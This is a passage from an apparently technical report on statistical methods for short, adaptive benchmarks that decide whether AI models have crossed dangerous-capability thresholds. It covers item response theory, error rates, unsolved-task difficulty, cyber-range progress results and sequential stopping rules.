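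Tasks with higher discrimination lose more of their information when their difficulty is misjudged. When ability equals task difficulty, a task with a = 2.5 provides almost three times as much information as one with a = 1.5, but two units away it provides less than half as much. If an evaluator is unsure of the difficulties, somewhat less discriminating tasks with varied difficulties are therefore safer than a set of the most discriminating ones.

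### Missed crossings and false alarms

The required standard error depends on which mistakes the evaluator can tolerate. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai, 2011) describes a standard way to set this requirement for tests with a pass mark. The designer defines an indifference region around the pass mark, containing abilities so close to it that neither a pass nor a fail would be a serious error. The test then has to be reliable at the edges of this region and beyond.

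Suppose the region extends 0.4 units either side of the cut. On a task at the cut, a model at the upper edge has a 65% chance of passing, compared with 50% for a model exactly at the cut. The table assumes that all tasks have a = 1.5 and are at the cut, and that errors in the ability estimate are normally distributed. The alarm line is the estimate at which the evaluator reports a crossing, which can differ from the cut.

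| Tasks | Alarm line | Standard error | Missed crossings, model 0.4 above the cut | False alarms, model 0.4 below the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | at the cut | 0.42 | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | at the cut | 0.30 | 9% | 9% |
| 40 | at the cut | 0.21 | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.3 below the cut | 0.30 | 1% | 37% |
| 40 | 0.15 below the cut | 0.21 | 0.5% | 12% |

With 20 tasks, the standard error is about 0.30, so the model's ability, which is 0.4 above the alarm line, is about 1.34 standard errors above it. A normally distributed error would hide the crossing about 9% of the time. Lowering the line by 0.3 increases the distance to 0.7 and reduces the miss rate to about 1%. But a model 0.4 below the cut is then only 0.1 below the line, so it sets off a false alarm 37% of the time instead of 9%.

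Moving the line trades one kind of error for the other without making the test more accurate. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, compare it to choosing the cutoff for a medical test, which balances missed patients against healthy people wrongly flagged. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of error. An evaluator with 40 tasks and a slightly lowered line makes fewer errors of either kind than one with 20 tasks and a much lower line. A false alarm rate of 37% may still be acceptable if a false alarm only leads to a full run of the benchmark, but it is harder to defend if every alarm delays a product.

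In practice the line is a whole number of passes. For 20 tasks located at the cut, the cut corresponds to ten passes. If the evaluator counts ten passes as a crossing, the exact error rates for models 0.4 from the cut are 6% missed crossings and 13% false alarms. Requiring eleven raises missed crossings to 13% and lowers false alarms to 6%. Requiring only eight gives 0.7% missed crossings and 42% false alarms, close to the 1% and 37% in the table.

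The evaluator can also work backwards from the error rate to the number of tasks. If w is the distance from the cut to the edge of the region, and z is the number of standard errors needed for the chosen miss rate, then the number of tasks is

n = 4z² / (a²w²)

For a 5% miss rate, z is 1.645, so with a = 1.5 and w = 0.4 the evaluator needs about 30 tasks. A 1% miss rate requires about 60. Halving w to 0.2 quadruples the number of tasks, so a 5% miss rate then requires about 120.

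These rates depend on the tasks' true discrimination, and selection tends to favour tasks whose discrimination has been overestimated. If the estimate is 1.5 but the true value is 1.0, an evaluator using 20 tasks would expect to miss 9% of models that are 0.4 above the cut, but would actually miss about 19%.

### When a test is too short for a verdict

Emons and colleagues studied this problem for the questionnaires doctors use to decide who needs treatment, which often have 15 questions or fewer. They called a person reliably classified if the test would classify them correctly in at least 90% of repetitions. For tests of different lengths, they calculated how far from the cut a person must be to meet this standard, and how many of the people above the cut meet it. The results below are for questions with a = 1.5, all located at the cut. Abilities follow a standard normal distribution, and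 the last two columns differ in how much of the population is above the cut.

| Questions | Distance from the cut needed | Reliably classified, if half are above | Reliably classified, if 5% are above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 46% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 58% | 27% |
| 20 | 0.39 | 70% | 42% |
| 40 | 0.27 | 79% | 55% |

The distance from the cut needed for reliable classification is the same wherever the cut is, as long as the difficulty of the questions shifts with it. But when the cut is high, a smaller share of the people above it are classified reliably, because most of them are only just above it. Emons and colleagues therefore argue that the standard error alone does not show how good the decisions will be, since that also depends on how far test-takers are from the cut. Choosing better questions helps, but even with a = 2.5, a 40-question test reliably classifies only 71% of those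 above the highest cut.

The required distances apply to AI models if the item response model fits, but the percentages don't, because the next frontier model isn't a random draw from a normal distribution. The last column is probably the better guide, since the first models to cross a threshold are likely to be close to it, particularly if a developer tests every few weeks during training.

For decisions about individuals, Emons and colleagues recommend using at least 20 questions, and preferably 40, or combining a short test with other evidence. A study of back-pain patients, *Measurement precision of the Pain Catastrophizing Scale and its short forms*, warns against using scales of fewer than ten questions for such decisions, even if the questions are the best available.

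An evaluator could also allow a third outcome, "undecided". *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* gives a rule of thumb that a verdict has 95% confidence if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from the cut. With 20 tasks at the cut, the evaluator would report a crossing for 15 or more passes, no crossing for 5 or fewer, and "undecided" for 6 to 14. A model 0.4 above the cut would reach 15 passes only 23% of the time, and nearly all its other results would be undecided. Twenty tasks are too few for a confident verdict on models that close to the cut, but enough to identify models well above or below it. The evaluator could then give more tasks only to the undecided models, as tests that stop early do.

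### Correlated tasks

Adding up information across tasks is valid only if the tasks are independent given ability, meaning that once a model's ability is known, its result on one task does not help predict its result on another. Benchmark tasks often break this condition. Several tasks may use the same code repository or long document, and a model that misreads the document may fail all of them.

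Suppose the 20 tasks at the cut come in four groups of five, and that results within a group have a correlation of 0.25 after accounting for ability. The variance of the number of passes is then larger than for independent tasks by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2

The real information is 11.25/2, or about 5.6, the same as ten independent tasks would give. The evaluator reports a standard error of 0.30 when it is really 0.42, and expects to miss 9% of models that are 0.4 above the cut but actually misses 17%.

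Adding more tasks from the same four groups would help very little, because no matter how many were added, the total information would stay below 9, the equivalent of 16 independent tasks. Adding 20 tasks from four new groups instead would double the information from 5.6 to 11.25. For a fixed budget, it is therefore better to take one or two tasks from each of many sources than many tasks from a few.

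If a model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, running the same 20 tasks a second time gives the same results and adds no information. Repeating tasks helps when results vary between attempts, but it can't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks.

Selecting by fitted information can make the problem worse. When the same reference models pass five related tasks, that agreement may raise the fitted discrimination of all five. An evaluator who ranks tasks by information then picks all five. Selecting by mRMR or energy distance guards against this.

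To test for correlation, the evaluator subtracts each task's predicted chance of passing from the actual result and checks whether the differences for two tasks rise and fall together across the reference models. With 30 models, the correlation for a single pair has a standard error of about 0.18, so a true value of 0.25 is hard to tell from zero. Averaging over all pairs that share a source gives a more precise estimate. If there are too few models even for that, the evaluator can limit how many tasks come from each source.

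### Thresholds that need several skills

A dangerous capability may consist of several skills. To break into a company's systems, for example, an attacker might have to find a flaw in some software, write code that exploits it and then move through the network unnoticed. If the tasks on finding flaws discriminate best, selecting tasks by their information at the cut could fill the whole test with them. A model that is good at finding flaws but bad at everything else would then cause a false alarm. According to *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction*, questionnaire builders can rely mainly on item statistics when measuring one narrow ability, but should also consider content when measuring several.

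Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this matters less for Humanity's Last Exam. They conclude that its eight subject areas reflect one general ability. The better evidence for this is that subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers. In the four subjects with enough questions, ability estimates correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with overall ability. Their headline figure, which attributes 99.8% of the common variation between questions to a single factor, is weak evidence because they calculated it from a model that already assumes one ability. With 428 questions, the formula gives a value close to 100% even if each question is only loosely related to that ability. The correlations also come from 29 models of very different strength, so they provide little evidence about a single model that a developer has trained intensively in one skill.

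A content quota fixes how many tasks each skill gets, for example seven for each of the three break-in skills. Within each skill, the evaluator then selects the tasks with the most information at the cut. The quota may reduce accuracy only slightly, as the preference for variety did in the Microsoft spreadsheet study. It ensures that every skill is represented, but the test still gives a single total, so passes in some skills can offset failures in another.

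Separate cuts prevent this by requiring the model to reach a minimum in every skill, but they need far more tasks. Suppose a model is 0.4 above the cut in each of the three skills, and the tests' errors are independent. With seven tasks per skill, each test correctly places the model above the cut 79% of the time. All three do so only 49% of the time, so the evaluator misses more than half of such crossings. With 20 tasks per skill, the evaluator misses 25%. A single 20-task test misses 9%, and matching that rate with separate cuts takes about 39 tasks per skill, or 117 in all.

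Möltner and colleagues found a similar loss in a real exam. At Heidelberg's medical school, 147 students had to pass two written tests and one practical test. Each test had a reliability above 0.75, but for the combined decision, the estimated agreement between the verdict and the student's true standing was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This was partly because few students failed, and the measure tends to be low when one outcome is rare. Few models cross a capability threshold, too, so a benchmark could give a high percentage of correct verdicts and still be poor at detecting the models that cross.

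Whether to use a quota or separate cuts for a threshold depends on how the skills combine in use. Separate cuts make sense if the model is dangerous only when it can do every step alone. If a person or another program could supply the missing skill, a model that is weak in one skill may still be dangerous, and an evaluator who requires all three would miss it.

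## Estimating the difficulty of tasks no model has solved

To select tasks near a cut, an evaluator has to know how difficult they are. When the cut is above every current model's ability, many of the tasks near it are unsolved, and the pass matrix shows only that they are hard.

### Why the fitted difficulty has no upper limit

Fitting an item response model means finding the task difficulty, b, that makes the observed results most probable. For an unsolved task, every reference model failed, and the probability of that is the product of 1 − P over all the models, where P is a model's probability of solving the task. Raising b lowers every P, so the product keeps rising and no finite b maximizes it. The table shows this for a task with discrimination a = 1.5 and ten models with known abilities, spaced evenly from −1.5 to 1.5.

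| Assumed difficulty b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten models fail | 3% | 35% | 77% | 94% | 99% | 99.7% |

Ten failures make a difficulty of 1 implausible but hardly distinguish 4 from 6, or 6 from 60. If one of the ten models had passed, the best estimate would be about 1.9. The pass matrix also can't be used to rank the unsolved tasks, because their columns are identical.

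Any finite estimate therefore comes from a prior or from evidence outside the matrix. Suppose the evaluator's prior is that difficulties are normally distributed around 0. The most probable difficulty of the unsolved task is then 1.8 if the standard deviation is 1, 2.6 if it is 2, and 3.4 if it is 4. The ten failures are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the prior.

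### What this means for a high cut

In the previous section's 100-task example, the 30 hard tasks had difficulty 2, and the cut of 75 passes corresponded to an ability of about 1.4. If no model has solved those 30 tasks and their difficulty is really 4, the same cut corresponds to an ability of about 3.0. A model near the cut passes almost all of the other 70 tasks and gets its last few passes from the hard ones, so the ability that the cut corresponds to depends on how difficult the hard tasks are.

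Setting the cut directly at θ = 3 doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an evaluator keeps 20 unsolved tasks, assumes they all have difficulty 3, and reports a crossing when a model passes at least ten. If their real difficulty is 1.8, a model at θ = 2.6 passes 77% of them and almost always causes a false alarm. If their real difficulty is 4.2, a model at θ = 3.4 passes only 23%, and the evaluator almost always misses the crossing.

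Evaluators need difficulty estimates for unsolved tasks when they can keep only some of those tasks, or when they report a model's ability instead of the number of tasks it passes. They don't need the estimates if they keep every unsolved task and set the threshold as a number of passes.

### Human completion times

A task that takes an expert ten hours is usually harder for a model than one that takes ten minutes. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how closely human completion time is related to difficulty for models. They fitted the two-parameter model, with priors, to a pass matrix that covered several benchmarks and had about half its cells filled. For the 170 tasks with human completion times from METR, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of human time against fitted difficulty. The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log time, and each extra unit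 of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

Liu and colleagues used the line to predict human times for benchmarks without exact timings. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the time of the first human solution, although R² was only 0.45.

For an unsolved task, the evaluator has to estimate difficulty from the time people take. Inverting the line that predicts time from difficulty makes a task that takes people eight times as long as another log 8/log 2.26, or about 2.5, units harder. This overestimates the difference, because some of what makes a task slow for people doesn't make it hard for models. A regression of difficulty on time would have a slope only 81% as large and give about 2.1 units.

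Even with a good time estimate, a task's difficulty could fall within a wide range. If the time is off by a factor of two, the difficulty estimate is off by 0.85 units. On METR's tasks, for which Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 3.92, this changes a model's predicted chance of passing from 50% to 97% or 3%. On GDPval, a set of professional work tasks with a discrimination of 1.10, the chance changes only to 72% or 28%.

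The Cybench figures also exclude unsolved tasks, because Liu and colleagues found that their fitted difficulties were unreliable. An evaluator who places an unsolved task by its human time assumes that the line relating human time to difficulty continues beyond the strongest model's ability, where human data are also scarcest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a suite of cyber tasks in which AISI had timed experts on just over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and few people had attempted those. AISI adds that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and that it easily completes others that people find hard.

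If nobody has timed a task, an evaluator could ask a language model how long it would take a person. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On Cybench, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times, which would make tasks look harder than they are and cause false alarms.

### Ratings of a task's demands

An evaluator can also estimate difficulty from a task's content. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to rate each task from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. It then clusters the tasks by these ratings and keeps the most central task in each cluster. Because unsolved tasks can have different ratings, this method can keep several kinds of them, whereas clustering by models' results tends to put them all in one cluster.

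To predict a new model's results on the dropped tasks, Bean and colleagues fitted 16 logistic regressions, one for each demand, to its passes and failures on the kept tasks. They averaged the 16 predictions for each dropped task, then combined the result with a weighted average from the clusters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, they used 0.5% of the tasks to predict the full scores of the 95 newest models in their collection, with an average error of 2.9 percentage points. On science questions the average error was 11.1 points, compared with 5.1 for a method based on item response theory, but their method did better on mathematics and factual knowledge.

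The top of the scale is again an assumption. Bean and colleagues added an invented failure at difficulty 20 to each regression, though the ratings stop at 5. If a strong model passes every kept task, its results fit any curve that falls between the highest rating among those tasks and 20. The regression may then predict a pass on every dropped task, including ones far too hard for the model.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) used a similar approach for coding agents. It fitted a ridge regression that predicts a task's item response difficulty from features of its problem statement, reference solution, tests and code repository. On all four benchmarks tried, the regression predicted agents' results on held-out tasks significantly better than the agents' average success rates did.

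This is useful for ordering tasks, but it doesn't show that the predicted difficulties are right relative to a cut. Ge and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Adding three units to every predicted difficulty would lower all the probabilities without changing their order, so the AUC would stay the same. They also held out tasks at random from each benchmark, rather than holding out the unsolved ones.

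Factors other than required capability can affect a task's fitted difficulty, and a predictor trained on that difficulty learns their effects too. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) lists feasibility, strictness, familiarity and noise as possible factors. For example, a task with unusually strict tests may be predicted to be hard even though it requires no more capability than similar tasks.

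Even experts' difficulty labels can poorly predict which tasks models fail. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, gives results on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled Easy, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, so the labels may correctly identify the hardest challenges without marking even steps in difficulty below them.

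### Repeated attempts

A model that fails a task once might still pass it one time in ten or one time in a hundred. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the success rate is 1%, the evaluator needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 attempts.

A measured success rate also gives a finite difficulty. Rearranging the two-parameter formula gives

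b = θ + ln((1 − p)/p) / a

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to a model at θ = 1.5 and a task with a = 1.5.

| Success rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | Implied difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 59 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 299 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6.1 |

For a cut at θ = 3, the evaluator may not need hundreds of attempts. Tasks with difficulty 3 are the most informative at that cut, and the strongest reference model should pass such a task about once in ten attempts. If the model fails 29 times in a row, the task is probably harder than that. Twenty attempts per model were enough to solve most of the previously unsolved Leipzig questions described earlier.

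Rarer successes are expensive to find. At $3.26 an attempt, the median cost on SWE-bench Verified quoted earlier, 299 attempts cost about $975 for one task and about $29,000 for 30 unsolved tasks. The difficulty estimate also depends on the value the evaluator has to assume for a. A 1% success rate implies a difficulty of 3.3 if a is 2.5 and 6.1 if a is 1.0.

An evaluator may not learn much about the next model from one model's attempts. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge the task requires can fail all 299 attempts for that reason alone, and a later model that has the knowledge may pass immediately. Repeated failure is evidence about the tested model with its scaffold and token limit, and inferring the task's difficulty from it requires the item response model.

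### Partial progress

A long task can provide information even when no model completes it, if the evaluator records how far each model gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The steps run from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that they would take people 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. The step count showed that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway, whereas a pass matrix would have recorded it as failing, just like a model that couldn't complete the first step.

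But a model that completes half the steps may not have done half of what is difficult. The steps average less than 40 minutes of human work, but some may take minutes and others hours, and the hardest step for a model may be a short one. Suppose a run ends at the first step the model fails. If all 32 steps are equally hard, a model that averages 16 has about a 95% chance of passing each step and finishes about 22% of its runs. If step 17 is impossible for the model and the others are trivial, it also averages 16 steps but never finishes. Opus 4.6's ten unfinished attempts aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, since a model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

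One hard step can also hide how close a model is to completing a task. A model stuck at step 17 never attempts step 18, so its results can't show whether it lacks one skill or sixteen. If it lacks only one, a small improvement could take it from never completing the task to completing it almost every time.

Mythos Preview's results are consistent with a barrier of this kind. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the gain over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the runs that finished. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a clearer example. It simulates an attack on industrial control systems, but Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A later training checkpoint of the same model finished Cooling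 Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

An evaluator can test the steps that follow a hard one by starting the model from a prepared state in which the earlier steps are already done. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 for a four-stage task, with ten attempts at each stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports that two Gemini models failed every attempt, and that the upper bound on their chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. By the same calculation, ten failed attempts at the complete task would give an upper bound of 28%. The stage-based bound is much lower because it multiplies the chances for the four stages as if they were independent, and assumes that a prepared state is as good a starting point as one the model reaches itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites evidence that estimates built from stages can be too low. One possible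 reason is that a model that completes the early stages itself learns things that help it later.

Some tasks have no predefined steps to count. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted route for an attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Although this made the test easier than the one AISI had designed, the Astra models still solved it sooner than the experts who built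 it had expected.

### Choosing which unsolved tasks to keep

None of these sources can place an unsolved task precisely, but a range is often enough to decide whether to keep it. The evaluator can average a task's information at the cut over all the difficulties in its range. If every difficulty between b₁ and b₂ is equally likely, the average is

a × (P₁ − P₂) / (b₂ − b₁)

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances that a model at the cut passes a task of difficulty b₁ or b₂. The table uses invented tasks with a = 1.5 and a cut at θ = 3. The last row is a task of known difficulty that about half of the reference models pass.

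| Task | Evidence | Range of difficulty | Average information at the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | passed in 3 of 30 extra attempts | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.54 |
| B | human time only | 2 to 6 | 0.30 |
| C | human time, and no progress past the first step | 5 to 7 | 0.03 |
| D | reference results | 0 | 0.02 |

Task B's difficulty is very uncertain, but B provides about 12 times as much information as D at this cut. An evaluator who deletes all the unsolved tasks and keeps tasks like D therefore loses the more useful ones. An evaluator with a limited budget should keep A and B and can reasonably drop C, which would become useful if the cut were higher.

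These averages are somewhat optimistic, because a pass on a task of uncertain difficulty narrows the estimate of a model's ability less than a pass on a task of known difficulty. Errors that differ from task to task largely cancel. If each difficulty estimate is off by about one unit at random, the average over 20 tasks is off by only about 0.22. But if the evaluator estimates all 20 difficulties from human completion time, and time relates to difficulty differently for tasks beyond current models, all the estimates may be wrong in the same direction, and adding tasks doesn't help. Using several kinds of evidence reduces this risk.

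The evaluator should report the uncertainty in the difficulty estimates along with the selected tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026), a software security benchmark, reports this uncertainty for its 250 tasks using an item response model in which all tasks have the same discrimination. It estimates that 66 tasks are too hard for the strongest agent to solve more than half the time, with a 95% interval of 48 to 78, and its plot marks the tasks that every agent always or never solved. The count is more certain than the difficulty of each task, since a never-solved task probably belongs among the 66 whether its difficulty is just above the strongest agent's ability or far above it. For a threshold test, the evaluator would also need to state each kept task's difficulty range and the evidence for it, then recalculate the result using both ends of the ranges. If the result changes, the short benchmark does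 not establish whether the model has crossed the threshold.

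## Choosing tasks one at a time and stopping early

Every short benchmark described so far is a fixed list of tasks that the evaluator chooses in advance and runs in full on each new model. An evaluator who instead chooses each task after seeing the earlier results can match the tasks to the model and stop as soon as the results show whether it has crossed the threshold.

### The adaptive loop

Educational testers call this computerised adaptive testing. The evaluator starts with a pool of tasks whose discrimination and difficulty come from a fitted item response model, then repeats four steps:

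1. Estimate the new model's ability. Before any results, the estimate is the reference average, 0.
2. Run the remaining task with the most information at that estimate.
3. Update the estimate with the result.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose all tasks have discrimination 1.5, the pool has a task at every difficulty, and the prior for ability is a standard normal distribution. The first task has difficulty 0. The model passes it, which raises the ability estimate from 0 to 0.49. The model then passes a task of difficulty 0.49, raising the estimate to 0.87, and fails one of difficulty 0.87, lowering the estimate to 0.57. If the model had failed the first task, the next one would have been easier.

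Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this loop on language models during training. They fitted item response models to six question-answering benchmarks using 102 reference models, and ran the loop on six other models, each saved 61 to 94 times during training. For comparison, they chose tasks at random and scored each model by either its pass rate or an ability estimate.

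In the table, rank distance measures how badly a model's result on one benchmark predicts its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation is how much measured performance jumps between successive checkpoints. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Number of tasks | Random tasks, pass rate | Random tasks, ability | Adaptive tasks, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
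| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 tasks or more, using ability estimates accounts for most of the improvement in rank predictions, while choosing tasks adaptively makes training curves steadier. Adaptive tests also include fewer mislabelled tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, a random test of 100 tasks contained 0.75 mislabelled tasks on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive test. Mislabelled tasks tend to distinguish poorly between stronger and weaker models, so they are rarely the most informative tasks to choose.

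For one training run, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 tasks early in training and over 80 midway through, so no fixed length would have suited the whole run. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full score on several safety benchmarks from roughly ten adaptively chosen tasks.

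### Predicting 112 test sets from 16 tasks

An adaptive test can also draw on many benchmarks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 models on 109,564 tasks from 163 test sets, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and finance. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted an item response model to 55 of the models and tested it on the other ten. The item response model scores each AI model on a general ability and three narrower ones. At each step of the adaptive test, they chose the task that should most reduce the uncertainty in the scores they wanted to predict.

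After 16 tasks, the predictions for 112 test sets that the new models had not attempted were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 tasks, the error was below 6 points. Choosing tasks by information per expected token reduced the number of tokens a model had to process to reach the 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the tasks expected to use the fewest tokens did not work well.

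These are large savings for a broad profile of a model, but an error of 6 or 7 points is too big to judge whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. The splits were also random, so the test models were no stronger overall than the reference models, and the main analysis left out reasoning models. Dividing by cost also needs care in a threshold test, because it counts against long, hard tasks, which are expensive. The evaluator may end up inferring a model's ability on those tasks from its results on short, easy ones.

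### Why the pool still needs hard tasks

An adaptive test can give a strong model only the tasks that are in the pool. In the earlier 100-task example, 40 tasks had difficulty −2, 30 had difficulty 0 and 30 had difficulty 2, all with discrimination 1.5. Suppose the evaluator deletes the 30 hardest tasks because no reference model solved them. A new model at θ = 3 then passes nearly every remaining task, and the standard error of its ability estimate is 1.1 even after all 70. With the hard tasks in the pool, the standard error can fall to 0.3.

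Keeping unsolved tasks costs much less in an adaptive test than in a fixed one, because the evaluator runs them only when a model does well enough on the other tasks. On AutoformBench, where running the unsolved theorems could cost up to $11,800 per model, this would remove most of the reason for deleting them.

The evaluator needs a rough idea of how hard the tasks are. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the fitted item response model effectively assigns the same maximum difficulty to every task that no reference model solved. A stronger model quickly reaches these tasks, and the evaluator then has no basis for choosing among them. They therefore recommend regularly updating the item response model with results from newer models.

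If the evaluator assumes that the unsolved tasks are too difficult, a strong model may never reach them. In the 100-task example, suppose the model passes every task it gets. With an assumed difficulty of 2, the first unsolved task comes after about four passes on medium tasks. With an assumed difficulty of 5, the unsolved tasks seem so uninformative that all 30 medium tasks come first, and a 20-task test would end without any hard tasks. An evaluator can prevent this by adding a few unsolved tasks whenever a model passes nearly everything else.

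### Testing only whether a model is above the cut

A threshold decision does not require a precise ability estimate. Mastery testing, a branch of educational testing, is used only to decide whether ability is above a cutoff. One of its main stopping rules is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose all tasks are independent and equally hard. A model at the lower edge of the indifference region around the cut passes each task with probability 0.4, and a model at the upper edge passes with probability 0.6. The evaluator wants at most 5% missed crossings at the upper edge and 5% false alarms at the lower edge.

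After each result, the evaluator calculates how much more probable the results so far are for the upper model than for the lower one. A pass is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable for the upper model, and a failure is 1.5 times as probable for the lower one. A pass and a failure cancel, so the ratio is

1.5^(passes − failures)

The evaluator reports a crossing when this ratio reaches some limit A. Every sequence of results that ends in such a report is then at least A times as probable for the upper model as for the lower one. Adding up all those sequences gives

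chance of a correct report ≥ A × chance of a false alarm

The evaluator wants these chances to be 95% and 5%, so A = 0.95/0.05 = 19. By the same argument, the evaluator reports no crossing when the ratio falls to 1/19. Since 1.5⁷ is 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6, the test stops when passes and failures differ by 8.

Because 25.6 is more than the required 19, the actual error rate at each edge is 3.8%. The table shows how long the test lasts for models of different strengths.

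| Chance of passing each task | Average number of tasks | Reported as crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 37 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 53 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 37 | 96% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | nearly 100% |

A fixed test needs about 65 tasks for 5% error rates, or 76 to match the 3.8%. The sequential test takes 37 on average for a model at either edge, and far fewer for a model well away from the cut. It saves almost no tasks for a model exactly at the cut, where 18% of tests last more than 100 tasks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, notes the same problem in comparisons between models, where separating a close pair may take almost the full benchmark.

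The width of the indifference region largely determines how many results are needed. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives the standard approximation for this number, which is log(1/error rate) divided by the average evidence per result. Here each result moves the logarithm of the ratio by 0.405, and a model at the upper edge averages 0.2 more passes than failures per task, so the average evidence is 0.081. For a 5% error rate, dividing log 20, or 3.0, by 0.081 gives 37 results. If the edges were at 0.45 and 0.55 instead, about 149 results would be needed.

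The test guarantees nothing for models inside the region. A model with a pass probability of 0.55 is above the cut, but the evaluator misses its crossing 17% of the time. An evaluator who has to catch every model at or above the cut should therefore put the region's upper edge at the cut and accept more false alarms for models below it.

### When a missed crossing costs more

The two error limits can differ. Suppose the evaluator accepts 10% false alarms but only 1% missed crossings. The evaluator then reports a crossing when the ratio reaches 0.99/0.10 = 9.9, which takes six more passes than failures. The evaluator reports no crossing when the ratio falls to 0.01/0.90 = 1/90, which takes twelve more failures than passes.

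The evaluator now misses 0.7% of upper-edge models and raises a false alarm for 8.7% of lower-edge ones. The test averages 29 tasks for an upper-edge model, 52 for a lower-edge one and 72 for a model at the cut. Most of the extra tasks go to models below the threshold, because the evaluator needs stronger evidence before clearing them.

### Stopping at a maximum length

Evaluators have limited budgets and task pools, so they usually set a maximum number of tasks. If the test reaches that maximum, they decide based on the results so far. In the worked case with equal error limits, a maximum of 100 tasks raises the error rate at the edges only from 3.8% to 4.4%. A maximum of 50 raises it to about 8%, if a coin toss settles ties.

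Bartroff and colleagues simulated such tests with a real pool of 1,136 exam questions, a maximum of 50 questions per test and a nominal error rate of 5%. The tests wrongly failed 16% of candidates at the upper edge, which is equivalent to missing a crossing. Lowering the nominal rate to 0.1% did not help, because nearly every test then ran to the maximum. The evaluator can reduce the miss rate to 5% by requiring stronger evidence for a "below" verdict at the maximum length, but in the simulation this raised false alarms at the lower edge from 17% to 40%.

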